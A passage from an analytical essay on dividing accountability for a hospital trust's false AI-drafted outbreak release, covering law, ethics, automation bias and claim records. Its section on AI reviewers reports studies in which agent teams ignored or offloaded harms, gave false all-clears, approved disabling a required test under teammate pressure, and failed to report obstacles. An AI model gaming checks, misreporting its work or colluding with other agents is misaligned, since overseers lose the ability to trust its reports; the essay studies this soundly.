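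The woman with the red wound could argue that she was a patient of the trust too, and that it misled her about whether she had been exposed. She would still have to show that she relied on the release and that a call would have led to earlier treatment. The trust might answer that a statement to newspapers is not advice to a particular patient. A court might well find that the missed call was itself negligent, and then she would not need the argument about the release.

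### The hospital's chief executive under each approach

The table applies each approach to the outbreak release as if that approach governed such statements. It assumes that the chief executive honestly believed the figure but signed without checking it.

| Approach | What a court would ask | Chief executive | Hospital trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control (*Janus*) | Who had ultimate authority over the words, and did they know? | Probably a maker, but not a fraudster | Also a maker, and also without intent |
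| Certification (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Did the signatory have a sufficient basis for vouching? | At risk, unless the law requires knowledge or recklessness | Answers for its own report |
| Inquiry (Rule 11) | Did the signatory check as a reasonable person would? | In breach | In breach through its officers |
| Attribution (*Moffatt*) | Did the organisation take care over what it told people? | Usually not personally liable | Liable if carelessness caused harm |

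The deadline is the chief executive's best excuse under the inquiry approach, because Business Guides' lawyers avoided a penalty for their first, hurried application. But those lawyers depended on their client for the facts. The chief executive's own staff held the call log, and the infection-control team would have given the number 171 if asked.

Suppose instead that the chief executive had asked who had checked the figure, and a senior nurse had opened a log in which a colleague had wrongly marked every patient as called. The chief executive would have had a sufficient basis and made a reasonable inquiry, and so would not be at fault under any of the approaches that focus on the individual. The trust could still be liable to a patient for the colleague's careless record-keeping.

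A chief executive who signs a statement without asking whether it is true escapes liability only where the law requires knowledge or recklessness. Even there, if the press office had warned them that its model's drafts sometimes presented plans as finished work, signing without asking would begin to look reckless. American courts could then treat them much as they treat someone who knew the statement was false.

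## How should accountability be divided among drafters, reviewers and signatories?

The law of signatures mostly deals with one person at a time, but the outbreak release passed through a press officer, a medical director and a chief executive, none of whom opened the call log. The hospital trust owes the 43 patients an answer whoever was at fault. It still has to work out what each of the three should answer for, if only to prevent a repeat.

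### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the two simplest solutions. Blaming only individuals punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, or lets a leader "take responsibility" and suffer nothing for it. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused, however much each did.

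On Thompson's test, a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson points out that the excuse officials often give, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," would excuse each person in turn and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It is no excuse if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular one. A rushed afternoon and a drafting tool known to invent details make such mistakes probable, so the chief executive can't avoid responsibility just by saying that nobody had pointed out the sentence about the 214 patients.

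Thompson also advises describing the failure narrowly. "The trust misled 43 patients" identifies no one responsible, whereas "the press office published a figure from a plan" points to the press officer, and "the trust's procedure never required anyone to open the log" points to whoever wrote the procedure. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the outbreak release looks fragmented. The medical director may bear little of it if the trust asked only for a clinical check.

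Even after everyone has been blamed for their part, the total blame may be much less than the harm. The press officer's lapse took a few seconds, but a patient who ignored an infection because of it could die. Thompson therefore turns to the organisation's design, and proposes naming overseers in advance who are accountable for monitoring its structure and for changing it or recommending changes. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands, though with more precise duties. At the trust, one person could be accountable for how it drafts and checks public statements. If a second release failed in the same way as the first, that person would have to explain why.

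### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe that helped to start the accident had also caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

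The press officer could change any word of the draft and could have phoned the infection-control team. That is far more control than those operators had, so the press officer should not be excused altogether. But other people probably chose the model, left it unconnected to the log and set the deadline, and disciplining the press officer alone would hide those decisions. The medical director's position is closer to that of Elish's operators if the press office handed over a finished draft without its sources and the trust later pointed out that a doctor had approved it.

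People also push blame onto the software. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which employees working with AI tools presented as "employees" felt able to shift accountability onto the tools. A press office that lists its model as a junior writer on the staff chart may therefore get less careful editing.

### Principals and proxies

Garcia-Godinez separates blame for what has happened from the duty to compensate for it. If an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or ought to have known about the defect, both are to blame, and the blame isn't halved between them. Garcia-Godinez compares them to gang members who kill someone together, each of whom is to blame for the killing. A good excuse, such as ignorance that was nobody's fault, can reduce or remove the blame.

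If a spokesperson acts within the authority a company has given them, the company is the author of the announcement and must compensate anyone the announcement harms. If the spokesperson goes beyond that authority, the announcement is the spokesperson's own, and the spokesperson owes compensation to the company.

In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, an announcement is the spokesperson's own if they disregarded relevant information or followed the company's instructions negligently. This causes trouble for the outbreak case, because the press officer arguably disregarded relevant information by not looking at the log, so the trust could say that the false sentence was never its claim. The patients cannot know how carefully the press office worked, yet the more careless it was, the less the trust would owe them. Under Lackey's view, a careless spokesperson still binds the group, which is a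 better result. Garcia-Godinez allows that the company may also be liable if it supervised the spokesperson badly, and treats an employer's liability for a negligent employee as a separate matter, so the trust would probably have to pay anyway. The press officer's carelessness should affect what they owe the trust without changing what the trust owes the patients.

### If the signatory answers for everything

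The simplest rule for dividing accountability makes one person answer for the whole text. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) argues that accountability for a paper's content comes with submitting it and falls on a named guarantor, whoever or whatever wrote the paper. The philosophy journal *Ethics* similarly requires authors to take full moral and legal responsibility for their submissions, including for sources they fail to cite, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025).

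Under this rule, the chief executive is accountable for the sentence about the 214 patients. Nobody has to reconstruct who wrote what, patients know whom to write to, and the signatory cannot escape accountability by blaming the model. The rule also gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions before signing.

The rule works less well for assigning blame. It would blame a chief executive who asked, and whose staff relied on a wrongly ticked log, as much as one who never opened the file, so it wouldn't reward anyone for asking. In *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, Helgesson and Eriksson (2017) make a similar objection about research fraud: they think it unreasonable to hold every author, or one particular author, morally responsible for all aspects of a fraudulent paper, and more constructive to specify who is responsible for which tasks. The signatory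 can still be the person who has to reply to the patients and get the statement corrected.

### If people answer for the claims they can defend

Journals bar AI systems from authorship because the systems can't take responsibility for a paper. Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, replies that many human authors can't either. In a large medical study, one person may run a single hospital's part of a trial while another analyses data without understanding much about the hypothesis. Often nobody can verify that all the data were collected and analysed properly. Levy sets out three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, which might let AI systems in. They could enforce it strictly, which would exclude many people who now count as authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

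Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, develops the last option into a test for individual claims. A contributor has "authorial warrant" for a claim if they can understand, justify and defend it without treating a model's output as sufficient justification. Warrant is harder to keep after what Mirończuk calls cognitive delegation, which means using a model's output to decide what to claim or how to interpret the evidence. Routine delegation, such as formatting or correcting grammar, doesn't normally affect the substance.

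The press officer probably thought of drafting as routine. But it also involved deciding whether the calls had taken place, which on this account is cognitive delegation. Mirończuk recommends a different check for each kind of task, such as running tests on computer code and consulting the original source for a citation. For language editing, the check is to compare versions for changes in meaning. Even without the call log, comparing the minutes with the release would have shown that the release reported a plan to contact patients as a completed task.

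However, if people answer only for claims they can defend, nobody answers for the sentence about the 214 patients, because nobody could defend it. Assigning blame this way rewards people for knowing little. The rule works much better as a condition for publishing, so that no claim goes out until a named person can defend it. The trust would then have had to find somebody who knew about the calls, and that person would have opened the log.

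Dividing responsibility claim by claim also leaves gaps. The Ethics Blog describes a reply to Levy by Gert Helgesson and William Bülow, who hold that authors answer for their own part but must also speak up if they suspect irregularities elsewhere. Under that rule, if the medical director had wondered how staff had reached 214 people so quickly, the director would have had to ask, although the calls weren't a clinical matter. A release can also mislead even if somebody can defend every sentence in it. "Our staff have spoken to 171 patients" is true, but without the total of 214 it could reassure the people staff had not reached. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, makes the same point about scholarship, that every citation in a historical report can be genuine and the report can still fail to support its main conclusion. So one person also has to answer for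 the overall impression.

### If the institution answers outside and divides blame inside

Under a third arrangement, the trust itself must answer the public, correct the statement and pay any compensation, and it decides afterwards who within it fell short. The 43 patients then have a single point of contact and don't need to know how staff divided the work.

The internal part may never happen, or it may happen privately and leave the most junior person with the blame. Thompson makes a similar criticism of the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which produced a detailed history and recommended reforms but deliberately declined to judge individual officials. He thinks that an analysis without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. The trust could reduce this risk by publishing which steps failed and whose roles they belonged to, without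 necessarily naming junior staff. The review should report to the board, because the chief executive's signature is part of what it has to examine.

These arrangements are compatible if each covers a different duty. The trust answers to patients, a named person defends each claim, and the chief executive answers for whether every claim had such a person and whether they had time to check it. The press officer then answers for putting forward a claim without a source, but not for the deadline or the choice of software.

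### How much a second reviewer adds

An organisation that has published something false often adds another stage of approval. Whether this helps depends on numbers that few press offices know, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a document contains 40 checkable claims, more than most press releases but not many for a report, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is

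1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

If each of a document's 40 claims has a 2% chance of being false, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces that chance to 0.4%. The chance of at least one error in the document then falls to 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. How much another reviewer helps depends on whether that person misses the same errors as the first.

| Review | Chance that a given claim is still false | Chance of at least one error in 40 claims |
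| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 55% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 0.4% | 15% |
| A second who misses the same errors | 0.4% | 15% |
| A second who catches half of what the first missed | 0.2% | 8% |
| A second, fully independent, who catches 80% | 0.08% | 3% |

The medical director and the chief executive would be close to the third row for the sentence about the calls, because both were working from the same page and neither had the log. Reviewers are more independent when they consult different evidence, so a nurse with the log would have helped more than another three executives reading the draft.

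Making fewer claims also reduces the risk of error. With ten claims and no reviewer, the chance of an error is 18%, almost as low as with 40 claims and one good reviewer. Models easily pad drafts with plausible detail, and someone has to check each addition.

### Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

The example's assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of errors may be optimistic because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as the tendency "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it, following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag.

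Biro and colleagues ran the test closest to the hospital's situation. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. According to epocrates, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

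The study was small and used fictitious messages, so it can't give a precise catch rate for real ones. Taken at face value, it suggests that physicians caught about 30% of the errors. At that rate, the invented example would have a 43% chance of an error remaining after one reviewer and a 33% chance after two independent ones. It would take five such independent reviewers to do better than the single reviewer who catches 80%.

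Experience seems to help only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, and the radiologists were assigning categories, not reviewing prose. The studies in that review didn't directly test the common suspicion that fluent text makes automation bias worse.

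Other evidence is more encouraging. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and details of tests in AI-drafted notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. Doctors who had its help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, though that could also mean that the doctors who had the chatbot paid it little attention.

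The clinicians who corrected those notes had usually been in the room with the patient, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered. This probably explains much of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check. The trust's medical director knew about infections but had no memory of the phone calls to compare with the draft. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. *For the record* makes this point about clinical notes, and it applies equally to a release that leaves out 43 people.

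Better models may not solve this. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* warns that as models improve, obvious errors may become rarer while the remaining ones get harder to recognise. If so, both the 2% error rate and the 80% detection rate in the arithmetic would fall.

*Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. The trust could ask the infection-control team, "How many exposed patients have you reached?" before showing them the draft. In this case the team would have answered 171, which obviously conflicts with the draft's "all 214". A reviewer who is shown "all 214" and asked whether it looks right has much less reason to check the records.

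### When the reviewers are AI agents

A press office might respond by having one AI agent check another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and small for two less capable ones.

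Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data. When they found harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the models, a single agent did 24 points better than a team, but the advantage shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviour explained much less of the gap.

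Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was in charge of the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. This agent resembles Thompson's overseer, but it can only do the checking and can't be held accountable for it. The experiments involved software and consulting proposals and used only Claude models, so they are indirect evidence about press releases.

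*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested how well models check their teammates' work for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, Argon gave a false all-clear in 6% of runs, while Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. Agreement among agents can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to disable a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed it. Approval from several AI reviewers may therefore give little more assurance than approval from one.

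Models also don't always report what they failed to do. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. A press office that connects its model to the call log should therefore confirm that the model opened the log, since a model that couldn't might write from the minutes without saying so.

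### A record of claims

If each claim needs somebody who can defend it, the trust needs to write down who that is. A workable record has one row for each claim that readers might act on, showing the claim's source, who checked it and who can correct it.

| Claim in the release | Source opened | Checked by | Who can correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff had reached 171 of 214 exposed patients by 5 p.m. | Call log, 5 p.m. | Infection-control nurse | Head of infection control |
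| No patient has become seriously ill | Ward records, 4 p.m. | Senior ward nurse | Medical director |
| The helpline is open until 10 p.m. | Staff rota and a test call | Press officer | Press office |

The original sentence would have failed at the second column because its only source was the minutes of a planning meeting. A press officer who had to write "minutes, plan to call" beside "have been contacted" would probably have seen the problem. If nobody can fill in a row, the trust removes the claim or rewrites the sentence to say what it does know. A model can list the claims in its draft, but a person has to open the source and enter their own name.

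The last column matters after publication. When the woman with the red wound rings to say that nobody has called her, the press office knows whom to ask, and the head of infection control can change the figure without waiting for the people who approved the original. Jing similarly asks that readers of published interpretations be able to return to the materials, tell facts from inferences, see when a conclusion should be withdrawn and find somebody responsible for it.

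The record doesn't need to include the prompts or every version of the draft. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) proposes "ownership checkpoints" at which somebody must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. Ye warns that detailed logs of how people use AI can become a means of surveillance, and that workers who lose credit for using AI will hide it. In a survey of 32,352 workers described in the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off its output as their own. A record of sources still works if the press officer doesn't disclose using AI, because a false claim lacks a good source however it was written.

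The chief executive should read this record along with the release. Asking the nurse about one random row would take a minute and show whether the checks were real. The trust can also use the record in any public note about what it checked.

### Cost and box-ticking

Checking AI drafts can use up the time they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that health workers used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the many messages that got no response, which gave staff more to read.

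If each claim took three minutes to check (an invented figure), a press release with eight claims would take 24 minutes and a 40-claim report would take two hours. The trust had an afternoon, so it had time for the 24-minute check. The press officer doesn't need a record for statements about visiting hours or a new logo. An organisation that doesn't have time to check a long report can publish a shorter one.

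Because checking takes time, people are also tempted to fill in the record without doing it, as the robo-signers at the mortgage companies did. A press officer with ten minutes left can type "call log" and a nurse's name into the table without ringing anyone. Requiring the nurse to enter the figure, instead of ticking a box beside it, makes this harder, because the nurse must look the figure up or invent it. The trust could also put known errors into practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and replace the invented 80% with the share its reviewers catch.

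A signed record can also create a new crumple zone. If the log was wrong because the ward was short of staff, the nurse named in the third column is the easiest person to blame. The review should cover who set the deadline and who decided how many people would make the calls, as well as who signed the row. The nurse also needs the power to hold the release until the figure is right, even when the chief executive wants it out by six o'clock.
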